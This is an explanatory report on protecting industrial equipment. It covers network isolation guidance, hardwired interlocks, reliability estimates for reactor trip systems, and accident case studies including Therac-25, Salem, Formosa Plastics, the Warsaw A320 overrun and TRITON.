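Several governments now want operators to be able to cut their most important equipment off entirely. On 28 July 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with its Australian counterpart, the FBI and international partners. The guidance is part of CI Fortify, a critical infrastructure programme that CISA launched in May. The programme is not binding, but operators who ignore it may find their decision hard to defend after an incident, according to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* mentions advanced AI among the technologies that are making attackers more capable.

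The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) calls physical isolation the most effective form of protection. It distinguishes isolation, the ability to disconnect vital equipment and carry on working, from physical separation, which means that the equipment shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks. Isolation requires separation first, and a good deal of preparation. A control system may depend on the office network for the correct time, checking passwords or restoring backups, and nobody may notice until the connection is lost. The guidance therefore recommends regular tests that isolate all vital systems together, because a test of only one can miss such dependencies.

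The agencies give the example of a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in stages as the threat grows. It first stops remote workers from reaching the control systems, then stops remote access from within its own premises. Next it cuts every link between the control systems and other networks, then the less important links to other utilities. Finally, it isolates the vital systems completely. Staff then have to do by hand, possibly for a long time, some of the work that computers did by exchanging messages. The agencies acknowledge that full isolation may be impractical for companies with scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. They advise these companies to strengthen the boundary around their control systems and to prepare to rebuild those systems quickly.

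Isolation on demand, unlike a data diode, also depends on someone deciding to disconnect. The operators of the smaller Polish heat plant could probably have shut the attackers out by cutting its outside connections at any time in the week before the attack, but they did not know the attackers were there.

The agencies acknowledge that isolated equipment misses security updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and staff rely more on removable media, which may carry an infection. Data diodes could keep some information flowing during a long period of isolation, and the agencies consider them safer than ordinary network gateways if the owner designs, configures and maintains them properly. The danger they name is that an owner could disrupt the plant by installing a diode where programs need replies. They do not mention data leaking backwards through a diode.

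## How do hardwired interlocks work, and how often do they fail to act?

A hardwired interlock is usually a loop of wire that carries a small current, and the machine can run only while that current flows. Each safety condition has a switch in the loop, and the switches are wired in series, so opening any of them stops the machine. The word comes from nineteenth-century railways, where sliding bars between the levers in a signal box kept a signalman from clearing a signal until the points (the movable rails) were in the right position.

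### A guard door

The drive belt of the workshop's compressor runs behind a guard door. The motor needs far more current than a small door switch can carry, so a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) connects the motor to the supply. An electromagnet holds the contactor closed against a spring. The magnet's current passes through the door switch, the 9.5-bar pressure switch, a stop button and a contact that the controller operates. When someone opens the door, the door switch cuts this current and the spring opens the contactor, which disconnects the motor.

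A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut also stops the motor. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip", where a trip is a protective shutdown. If opening the door instead sent a current to switch the motor off, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody opened the door and the belt kept moving.

Some faults can still keep the motor running. Contacts can weld together, a spring in the switch can break, or two damaged wires can touch and carry the current around the switch. Designers choose door switches in which the door forces the contacts apart, and often fit two switches and two contactors. They also use relays whose contacts are mechanically linked, so that a welded contact prevents the next start. Closing the door should not restart the machine, because somebody may be behind it. Instead, a person has to press a separate reset button. If the machine keeps turning after it loses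 power, the door also needs a lock that stays engaged until the machine stops.

A good de-energise-to-trip circuit should fail mostly by stopping the machine unnecessarily. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), which Idaho National Laboratory prepared, includes figures from a Norwegian offshore oil and gas handbook that fit this pattern. A hardwired chain of one input, one logic unit and one output has about one false trip and 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours. The same chain has about 12 of each in an ordinary programmable controller and 8 of each in a programmable safety system. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of hardwired logic, because programmable devices can detect many of their own faults before they matter. The handbook's figures for logic units also rely heavily on manufacturers' estimates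 and expert judgement.

### Voting in a reactor trip system

A false trip interrupts the workshop for a few minutes, but it can make a power plant lose many hours of output. If a single sensor can trip the plant, every false alarm shuts it down. Requiring a second sensor to agree would prevent most false trips, but a fault in either sensor could then block a necessary one.

Two-out-of-three voting is a common compromise. Three sensors measure the same thing, and the plant trips when any two of them indicate danger. One sensor can fail in either direction without causing a false trip or blocking a real one. Relays can do this without a computer. Each of the three sensors, A, B and C, opens its contacts when it detects danger. The holding current has three parallel paths, one through the contacts of A and B, one through B and C, and one through A and C. If only A detects danger, the path through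 B and C still carries the current. If A and B both detect danger, all three paths break and the plant trips.

US reactors designed by Westinghouse use a larger version with two-out-of-four voting for many measurements. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, describe what happens when, for example, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system gets too high:

1. Four channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, compare the pressure with a limit.
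2. Each channel that finds the pressure too high operates relays in both of two separate sets of logic, called trains.
3. A train that receives a trip from at least two of the four channels opens its own circuit breaker.
4. The two breakers are in series in the supply to the control rod drives, so either one can cut the power. The 40 to 60 rod assemblies then drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction.

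The fourth channel is useful during maintenance. Staff can bypass one channel to test it, and the remaining three still provide two-out-of-three protection.

Each breaker also has two coils that can open it. One holds the breaker closed and releases it when the coil loses power, while the other forces the breaker open when it receives power. The second coil used to work only when an operator pressed a button. Designers made it automatic after the first type of coil failed to open the breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983.

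### Why protection has its own sensors

Using one pressure gauge for both the controller and the interlock would save money but allow a common-cause failure. If the gauge stuck at 7 bar, the controller would keep the motor running and the interlock would not stop it.

An interlock can be much less effective if it shares a gauge with the controller. Suppose the controller lets the pressure run away once in ten years, and an interlock with its own gauge fails to act one time in 200. The tank would exceed its limit about once in 2,000 years. If the two share a gauge, and that gauge causes one in ten of the runaways, the interlock would not act in any of those, and the tank would exceed its limit about once a century.

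Separation also makes maintenance safer. Engineers often adjust control programs to save energy or improve the product, and a mistake in one of these changes should not be able to alter the protection. According to the NRC's 2026 review, chemical companies separate control from protection partly because a programmable controller runs many tasks on the same equipment, so one failure can affect them all. US design criteria for nuclear plants allow control and protection to share a component, such as a sensor, only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements after losing it.

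### From failure rate to failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the protection has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The failure target for each level depends on how often demands occur, and the standard classes demands as rare if they occur once a year or less.

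| Level | Rare demands: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

A level applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the contactor. Compliance requires meeting both the number and the standard's requirements for how engineers design, check and maintain the system.

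The compressor's high-pressure switch faces rare demands, since the controller normally stops the motor at 9 bar. A failed switch might therefore go unnoticed until somebody tests it. Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing reveals between tests, and *T* the time between tests. Just after a test the switch works. After a time *t*, the chance that it has failed is about *λt*, which rises steadily to *λT* just before the next test. The average is half of that:

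probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT*/2

With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this gives 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. The switch would fail to act about once in 230 demands, which is within the SIL 2 range. The approximation assumes a constant failure rate, tests that find every fault, and immediate repairs.

Testing every month instead would cut the figure to about 0.0004, or 0.04 percent. But if the compressor runs unprotected for an hour during each test, that adds up to 0.14 percent of the time, a much bigger risk than the remaining one from hidden failures. The workshop can stop the compressor before each test. Operators of a nuclear plant usually want to keep it running, so they need a second train to provide protection while staff test the first.

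### Why a second channel helps less than expected

Suppose the owner adds a second pressure switch of the same type, and either switch can stop the motor. If the switches failed independently, the pair's average probability of failure would be (*λT*)²/3, or about 0.000026. This is a little more than the square of 0.0044, because the chance of having failed is highest for both switches at the same time, just before the yearly test. The second switch would make the protection about 170 times better and bring it into the SIL 4 range.

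But both switches may have come from the same faulty batch, the same technician may have set them wrongly, or dirt in the air may have blocked both. The beta factor, *β*, is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from causes like these and disable the other channel too. If *β* is 0.1, the pair's probability of failure has two parts:

- **Independent failures** contribute (0.9*λT*)²/3, or about 0.00002.
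- **Common-cause failures** contribute 0.1*λT*/2, or about 0.00044.

The total is about 0.0005, which puts the pair in the SIL 3 range. Common causes account for 95 percent of that total, so the second switch makes the protection about ten times better, not 170 times.

More switches of the same type would add little. The Norwegian handbook halves the common-cause part of the failure probability when any one of three channels can act, since some shared causes don't affect the third. For two-out-of-three voting it doubles that part, because the system fails if any two channels fail together. With this voting, the workshop's protection would have a probability of failure of about 0.0009. Voting reduces false trips but is somewhat less safe than a pair in which either switch can act.

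The result depends heavily on *β*, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. The handbook suggests 3 percent for hardwired safety systems, 5 percent for programmable ones and 7 percent for ordinary industrial controllers. The US Electric Power Research Institute proposes 5 percent for digital nuclear plant equipment designed using its methods. Another nuclear case study used 17 and 21 percent for two kinds of processor. In an analysis of one digital system that starts emergency cooling, raising the assumed *β* from 1 to 10 percent made the system about 11 times more likely to be unavailable.

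Engineers can reduce *β* by physically separating channels or using a different design for each. The workshop's relief valve is a good second protection because it shares no wiring, power supply or electrical contacts with the pressure switch.

### The record of US reactors

The NUREG/CR-5500 series, from the Idaho laboratory, calculates how often reactor protection systems fail to act. The Westinghouse volume, by Eide and colleagues, reviews about 15,000 records from 1984 to 1995 and reports no failure of the whole system in 1,845 unplanned reactor trips.

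The absence of failures is reassuring, but it cannot establish that the probability of failure is very low. The researchers used a standard statistical method that counts zero failures as half a failure. They estimated 270 failures per million demands, and the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 1,000. Adding 3,262 tests of the trains lowered the estimate to 98 per million.

They then turned to the components, which had failed often enough for the failures to be counted. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would stop enough rods from dropping, and calculated the probability of each combination. This gave an estimate of about 22 failures per million demands, with a plausible range of 6 to 57. Common-cause failures made up 95 percent of the total, and independent failures alone would have given only about one per million.

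The largest contribution came from a pair of electronic cards, one in each train, that pass the trip signal to the breakers. These cards had failed twice in 7,424 demands, so the researchers estimated a failure probability of 0.00034 for each. If the cards failed independently, both would fail about once in nine million demands. The researchers estimated once in 100,000 demands, so about 3 percent of card failures are shared. The formula with a modest *β* describes the reactor system fairly well, but this doesn't independently test the idea, because the researchers built shared failures into their model.

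That 3 percent also rests on very little direct evidence. Maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, but the reactor was shut down and staff found the fault before restarting it. The study's main calculation leaves this event out and relies on the pattern of shared failures among other components. In 1991 staff at another plant did not notice that maintenance had damaged a card until after an unplanned trip, which the other train had carried out.

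The series also covered the other three US reactor makers, in NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and, for Babcock & Wilcox, *Reliability Study* (2002). The figures below are average estimates from fault trees.

| Reactor maker | Period | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | Share from common causes | Failures per million if operators can also trip the reactor |
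|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1984–1995 | 20 to 22 | 94 to 95% | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 5.8 | almost 100% | 2.6 |
| Combustion Engineering | 1984–1998 | 6.5 to 7.5 | about 99% | 1.6 to 5.7 |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | 1984–1998 | 1.6 | over 99% | 0.84 |
| Babcock & Wilcox, other plants | 1984–1998 | 0.78 | over 99% | 0.0087 |

These systems are much more reliable than the workshop's pair of switches, but they too fail mainly through common causes. In 1984, for example, General Electric plants had a problem with an unsuitable material that affected every valve used to release the control rods in a reactor. The manual trip button would not have helped, because its signal goes to the same valves. The NRC believes that testing a tenth of the rods every four months helped staff find such problems before they became catastrophic.

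Across all four makers, about 80 percent of shared problems came from ordinary wear or from equipment drifting out of its specified range, and these usually weakened components without disabling them. Design and manufacturing caused 7 percent, and human error 6 percent. At the Combustion Engineering plants, staff found nearly all component failures through tests or routine inspections. Only two were discovered when the reactor needed to trip, and neither was a shared failure.

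The Babcock & Wilcox results suggest that adding a different shutdown method is more useful than duplicating the first. At most of these plants, the breakers drop one group of rods and a separate electronic device drops another. At Davis-Besse, both methods drop the same rods, so a problem with those rods could make both fail, and the estimated probability of failure is twice as high. The Babcock & Wilcox volume used only about 600 records, so its better results than Westinghouse's may be partly due to limited data.

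The figure of 0.0087 per million in the last row, or one failure in 115 million demands, is hard to take literally. It comes largely from multiplying by an assumed 1-in-100 chance that operators fail to press the button, and no reactor fleet could produce enough operating experience to check it.

The period also matters. The Westinghouse count starts in 1984, just after Salem, so it leaves out the best-known failure of that maker's trip breakers. The researchers started there because the plants had changed the breakers and their maintenance. But if engineers restart the count after fixing each failure, the record will always look better than the system's performance at the time. Earlier estimates from whole-system records show how much such choices matter. A 1976 study that counted no failures in 110,000 trips, mostly on naval reactors, estimated 3 failures per million demands. A 1978 study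 that counted one failure in about 700 reactor-years estimated 110 per million.

Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, used records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate that ordinary low-voltage circuit breakers in US nuclear plants fail to open or close about 860 times per million demands. The older figure for reactor trip breakers with both coils working is about 16 per million. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the second coil and frequent testing are worthwhile.

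For reactor protection components, the NRC's 2026 review still uses figures based on the records from 1984–1995, when most of the equipment was analogue. Many plants have since installed digital equipment, and the records on it are poor. The reviewers provisionally identified 636 digital failures in an industry database covering 1997 to 2023. The database gave no cause for 89 percent of the hardware failures and 61 percent of the failures involving software, which makes it hard to tell whether those failures could also have affected the backup.

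### What the figures leave out

A test checks an interlock against its specification, so it can miss a mistake in the specification itself. If somebody sets the compressor's pressure switch to 12 bar by mistake and writes 12 bar on the test sheet, the switch can pass every test without ever protecting a 10-bar tank. According to the Norwegian handbook, manufacturers' failure rates often exclude faults in design, installation and operation.

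Software has the same problem. It doesn't wear out, but an error can lie hidden until particular conditions trigger it, and it then affects every computer running the same program. Analysts often set *β* to 1 for identical software, so they assume a second copy gives no protection against such errors. According to the Electric Power Research Institute, engineers generally think nobody can put a probability on the error itself, because each error is specific to its design, whereas risk analysts are willing to estimate one from data and expert judgement. Some use a generic figure of one failure in 10,000 demands, which may be a sensible placeholder but gives little information about any particular program.

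Bypasses can easily matter more than broken parts. Eide and colleagues included authorised bypasses in their calculations, including an assumption that one of the four channels in an older Westinghouse plant would be out for testing or maintenance about 6 percent of the time. Such calculations leave out unauthorised bypasses, such as a worker taping down a door switch to clear jams faster. If someone in the workshop bypasses both pressure switches for one eight-hour shift a year, the compressor is unprotected about 0.09 percent of the time, which is twice the pair's calculated probability of failure. People also tend to bypass interlocks when a machine is already giving trouble.

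The formula also assumes that demands are rare. With one pressure switch and one demand every ten years, the tank would exceed its limit about once in 2,300 years. If an AI planner pushed the pressure up to the switch's limit every hour, the tank would exceed its limit on the first attempt after the switch failed, so this would happen as often as the switch fails, about once in 114 years. The same is true of a guard door that people open many times a day, which is why IEC 61508 has separate targets for frequent demands. Under those targets, the pressure switch drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

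The average probability of failure on demand is almost meaningless against a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can disable an interlock will do so before creating the dangerous condition. Even a previously reliable interlock then has a probability of failure close to 1.

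## How have interlocks failed in accidents?

A system can lose an interlock's protection because a part wears out, designers leave the interlock out, operators bypass it, or attackers reprogram it. A working interlock can also block an action that somebody urgently needs. Better hardware would probably have prevented two of the best-documented accidents, the Therac-25 radiation overdoses and the explosion at Formosa Plastics. It would have made little difference to the airliner that ran off a runway in Warsaw, because its interlock worked as its designers intended.

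### Therac-25: software replaced the interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died from the overdoses or their complications. No government held an official investigation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, depositions and regulators' records.

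The machine produced X-rays by firing an electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that the beam had to be about 100 times stronger than in electron mode, where magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. The target, filter and magnets sat on a turntable. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient directly.

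An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate electronic circuits to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 because its computer could check the machine instead. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification.

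On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. One part of the program had already read the X-ray setting and set up the beam for it. Another part read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The program never compared the beam setting with the turntable position, and the screen showed that the beam was ready.

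When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the dose sensor. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (an older unit of radiation dose), but later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

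AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital started using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. It appeared only when somebody edited the prescription quickly, as experienced operators do.

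A different programming error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if a stored number was not zero. Leveson and Turner explain that the program added one to this number on each pass through a routine, but the number could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments. The patient should have received 86 rads but may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

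The Therac-20 is a good comparison because its software contained the error that caused the Tyler accidents. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited the settings. The same error killed two patients in Texas, but in Chicago the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off. This comparison covers only the Tyler error, but a hardware interlock on the turntable should also have stopped the Yakima overdose.

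After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch on the turntable, although it could not make the switch fail. It modified the machine and claimed that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. An independent consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked AECL to install one, but AECL did not do so at the time.

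In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective and told AECL that the machine needed a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final changes included that interlock, an independent position sensor, and a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. An existing interlock had shut off the beam during the Tyler malfunction, but it took 0.3 seconds, which was much too slow.

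Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reported that engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power still often replaced such interlocks with software. Where they kept the hardware, software often controlled it.

### Salem: neither breaker opened

On 25 February 1983 the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey was running at 12 percent power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later according to NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), or 25 seconds later according to a subsequent NRC analysis.

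The automatic signal failed because it relied on the first coil in each breaker, whose mechanism had stuck. The manual button worked because it used the second coil, which was made automatic only after this event. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributed the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The same poor maintenance had affected both breakers, making this a common-cause failure.

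Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, at 20 percent power. The operators had tripped the reactor manually, so it shut down and nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed. Staff investigated why they had done so, then restarted the reactor. They discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led them to look more closely at a computer printout. Single breakers at the site had already stuck on two occasions, one of them during a test in August 1982.

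The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine at that point, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice*. The same article says the failure could have caused a very serious accident at full power.

At a meeting about the NRC's response, W. Kerr questioned a proposal to add a different kind of shutdown system to Westinghouse reactors. Kerr asked how the fix matched the problem if the cause was poor maintenance and management. The question is fair, since a plant that neglects one device may neglect another. But the second coils at Salem were inside the same badly maintained breakers, and they worked both times. This suggests that a different mechanism can still work after neglect has disabled the first, although it does not make up for staff who restart a reactor without noticing that its protection has failed.

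### Formosa Plastics: an air hose bypassed the interlock

The Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that causes cancer. The reaction took place under pressure in large vessels called reactors. After each batch, an operator washed out the empty reactor and opened a valve at the bottom to drain the water. Opening this valve during a reaction would release vinyl chloride into the building, so an interlock kept the valve shut whenever the pressure was above 10 psi (0.7 bar).

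The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had also provided a way to bypass the interlock. If a reaction got out of control, operators might need to relieve the pressure by connecting the reactor to an empty one, which meant opening the bottom valve while the interlock held it shut. Borden fitted quick-release connectors that let operators attach an emergency air hose and force the valve open. The rules required a supervisor's permission, but anyone could use the hose without it, and nothing would show that the hose had been used.

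At about 10:30 p.m. on 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), the report of the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives the most likely sequence:

1. The operator went downstairs to drain D306 but walked to D310, which was in the same position in the next group of reactors. D310 was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi.
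2. The bottom valve would not open, because the interlock was working. The operator probably thought the valve was faulty.
3. The operator connected the emergency air hose and opened the valve, which released about 15,000 pounds (6.8 tonnes) of vinyl chloride.
4. Other workers tried to slow the release instead of leaving. The gas exploded within about five minutes.

Five workers died, three others were seriously injured, and the fire burned for two days. The operator was among the dead, so investigators had to infer the operator's thinking from the positions of the valves and hoses.

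The operator had no easy way to discover the mistake. The lower floor had no display showing whether a reactor was running, and operators there did not normally carry radios. After buying the plant in 2002, Formosa had also eliminated group leaders, the experienced workers in each area whom operators could ask for help.

The explosion at Illiopolis followed several warnings. In 1992 a team studying the plant's hazards recommended replacing the air hose system with one that needed a supervisor's key. Borden never did this, and a second study in 1999 accepted the existing arrangement. In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, emptied the wrong reactor. The Illiopolis managers thought this was barely relevant to them because the Baton Rouge reactors had no interlock on that valve. In February 2004 an Illiopolis operator used the air hose without permission and transferred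 the contents of a running reactor. The plant set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline.

The Board believed that physical control over the hoses, together with a strict bypass policy, would probably have prevented the accident. Formosa's other PVC plants later required a manager to sign a permit for each bypass, name the alternative protection, and review the bypass every 24 hours.

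Two-key locks can also fail when one person gets both keys. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each bottom valve had two locks, with one key for the cleaning operator and the other for the control room operator. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, as plant policy required, rather than leave the control room unattended. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second lock did little to prevent this because the control room operator never saw which reactor the key was for.

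### How common is bypassing?

The best-known figure on bypassing comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), which reported that people in German metalworking companies had bypassed about 37 percent of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. This appears to be an average of opinions, not a count from inspections, because the study's general questionnaire, which DGUV has published, asked respondents what percentage of devices they thought were bypassed permanently and what percentage temporarily.

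DGUV, the umbrella organisation for Germany's workplace accident insurers, ran a broader survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a bypassed safeguard. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 percent. Respondents also estimated that 10 percent of machines had a permanent bypass, which is particularly dangerous for anyone who does not know about it.

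These figures do not show whether bypassing has become less common since 2006. The first study covered protective devices and the second covered machines, which often have several devices. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media advertisements, which may have attracted people who already cared about the problem. More than half of the respondents thought bypassing had declined over the previous decade, and about a fifth thought it had increased. But even if the true figure is half the estimate, bypassing is far more common than the random failures engineers calculate for a good interlock.

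The answers about when and where people bypass safeguards are probably more reliable than the percentages. Respondents most often mentioned bypassing them to find and clear faults (63 percent), set up the machine (52 percent) and make repairs (51 percent). All three jobs may require a worker to watch a machine move with its guard open. About 45 percent said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as the door over the compressor's belt. Only 15 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

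Half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a bypass, and a fifth had seen the machine manufacturer's own staff bypass a safeguard. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 37 percent of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. Tolerance probably makes accidents more likely, but managers are also more likely to find out about a bypass after somebody gets hurt.

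The number of injuries is more uncertain. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) cites experts who attribute just over a quarter of machine accidents to bypassing. *GERMANY* (2022), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, attributes a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year to the new survey. But that survey asked only whether an accident had ever happened, so the figure must come from some other estimate.

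### Removing the reason to bypass

German accident insurers mostly blame the machine's design when workers bypass its safeguards. According to *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), workers usually bypass a safeguard because it makes a necessary job difficult or impossible. Telling them to follow the rules does not solve this, because they still have to do the job.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, takes a similar view. The current British version, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), is based on the third edition (ISO, 2024). According to the contents list of an earlier draft, designers should first try to minimise the motive for bypassing interlocks, and then add measures that make bypassing harder.

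To find the motive for bypassing an interlock, a designer lists the jobs that people do on the machine, including cleaning, adjustment and clearing jams. For each job, the designer asks whether a worker can do it with the interlock active, and whether bypassing the interlock would make it quicker or easier. If it would, the designer should try to change the machine. Suppose the compressor's drive belt keeps slipping and a technician needs to see why. Opening the guard door stops the belt, so the technician has a reason to tape down the switch. A window in the door would let the technician watch the belt with the door closed. Alternatively, the machine could have a maintenance mode in which the belt moves slowly, and only while the technician holds down a button.

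If people still have a motive to bypass the interlock, the designer can put the switch out of reach or use a coded switch that responds only to the matching part on the door. The control system can also check that the switch changes state when it should, since a door that never seems to open may have a taped switch. For key-operated interlocks, the draft also covers how to code the keys, keep them in place and control copies.

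The operator at Illiopolis acted because a valve seemed to be broken. A pressure gauge beside the valve might have removed that reason by showing that D310 was full. The gauge would have been cheaper than a new interlock and might have been just as effective.

### Warsaw: the interlock blocked the brakes

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in rain and a tailwind. The pilots used a higher approach speed, as the flight manual instructed, because the control tower had warned of sudden changes in the wind. According to the University of Bielefeld's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft touched the runway so lightly that its computers did not immediately register a landing.

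An A320 slows down on a runway mainly with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the ground. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Full use of the spoilers or reversers in the air could cause a crash, so the aircraft unlocked them only when the shock absorbers in both main landing gear legs were compressed. The wheel brakes instead required the wheels to be turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots (133 km/h), according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

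The aircraft's right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and its left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. According to the official report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, the pilot tried the brakes soon after the first contact, found that they did not work and asked the colleague in the right-hand seat for help. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left wheels touched down. By then, less than half of the 2,800-metre runway remained, and the aircraft was still moving at 154 knots (285 km/h). It ran off the end, hit an embankment and caught fire, and two people died.

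The delay used up 755 metres of runway and was one of several causes. The aircraft also landed fast and with a tailwind. A later analysis by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin identified basic causes that the official report mentions but does not include in its list of causes.

The delay in Warsaw did not require any component to fail, so more reliable hardware would not have prevented it. Relays wired to enforce the same conditions would have caused the same delay. The mistake was in the choice of condition. Both legs usually compress when an aircraft lands, but they may not if it touches down lightly on one side. Requiring compression of only one leg would have unlocked the spoilers much earlier, but it could also unlock them during a brief bounce, when the aircraft might still need to fly.

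Giving the pilots an override would create another problem. Borden added the air hose at Illiopolis so that operators could override an interlock that would have blocked an emergency action, and the hose then made the explosion possible. Where both acting and failing to act can kill people, an interlock needs a more accurate way to detect which is dangerous at the time, such as additional sensors. Making the interlock harder to override would not improve its accuracy.

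### TRITON: attackers changed the safety computer

The attackers who struck a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 had designed the TRITON malware to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The FBI blames a Russian government research institute for the attack, and warned in 2022 that the group was still targeting energy companies around the world. US prosecutors have charged an employee of the institute, Evgeny Gladkikh. They allege in the indictment that the attack caused two emergency shutdowns, SecurityWeek reported.

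The shutdowns were the safe outcome, and they support designing safety computers to stop the plant when their processors disagree. But this check protected the plant only because the altered code made the processors disagree. If the attackers had avoided that, the plant could have kept running without working protection, and its operators might not have known until they needed that protection.

Better hardware could have limited what the attackers could do. Relief valves and relay circuits would still work even if an intruder took over every computer in the plant. If a plant needs a safety computer, its owner can choose one with a physical switch that blocks program changes, but engineers have to turn the switch for every legitimate update and remember to turn it back.

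## How do force-limited robots keep contact from injuring people?

Engineers design force-limited robots so that they can bump into someone, or press against them, without injuring them. Interlocks, by contrast, usually keep people away from a moving machine. The typical force-limited robot is a light arm with rounded edges that passes parts to a person at a workbench, called a collaborative robot, or cobot. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), cobots can work without the fences and light curtains that surround ordinary industrial robots.

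The designer caps the robot's speed and the force and pressure it can apply to a person, a method called power and force limiting. Pressure is force divided by the area of contact, so a push that is harmless through a wide, flat pad can break the skin through a sharp corner.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the objects the robot handles and the space around it. ISO published the current edition of Part 2 in February 2025 (ISO, 2025).

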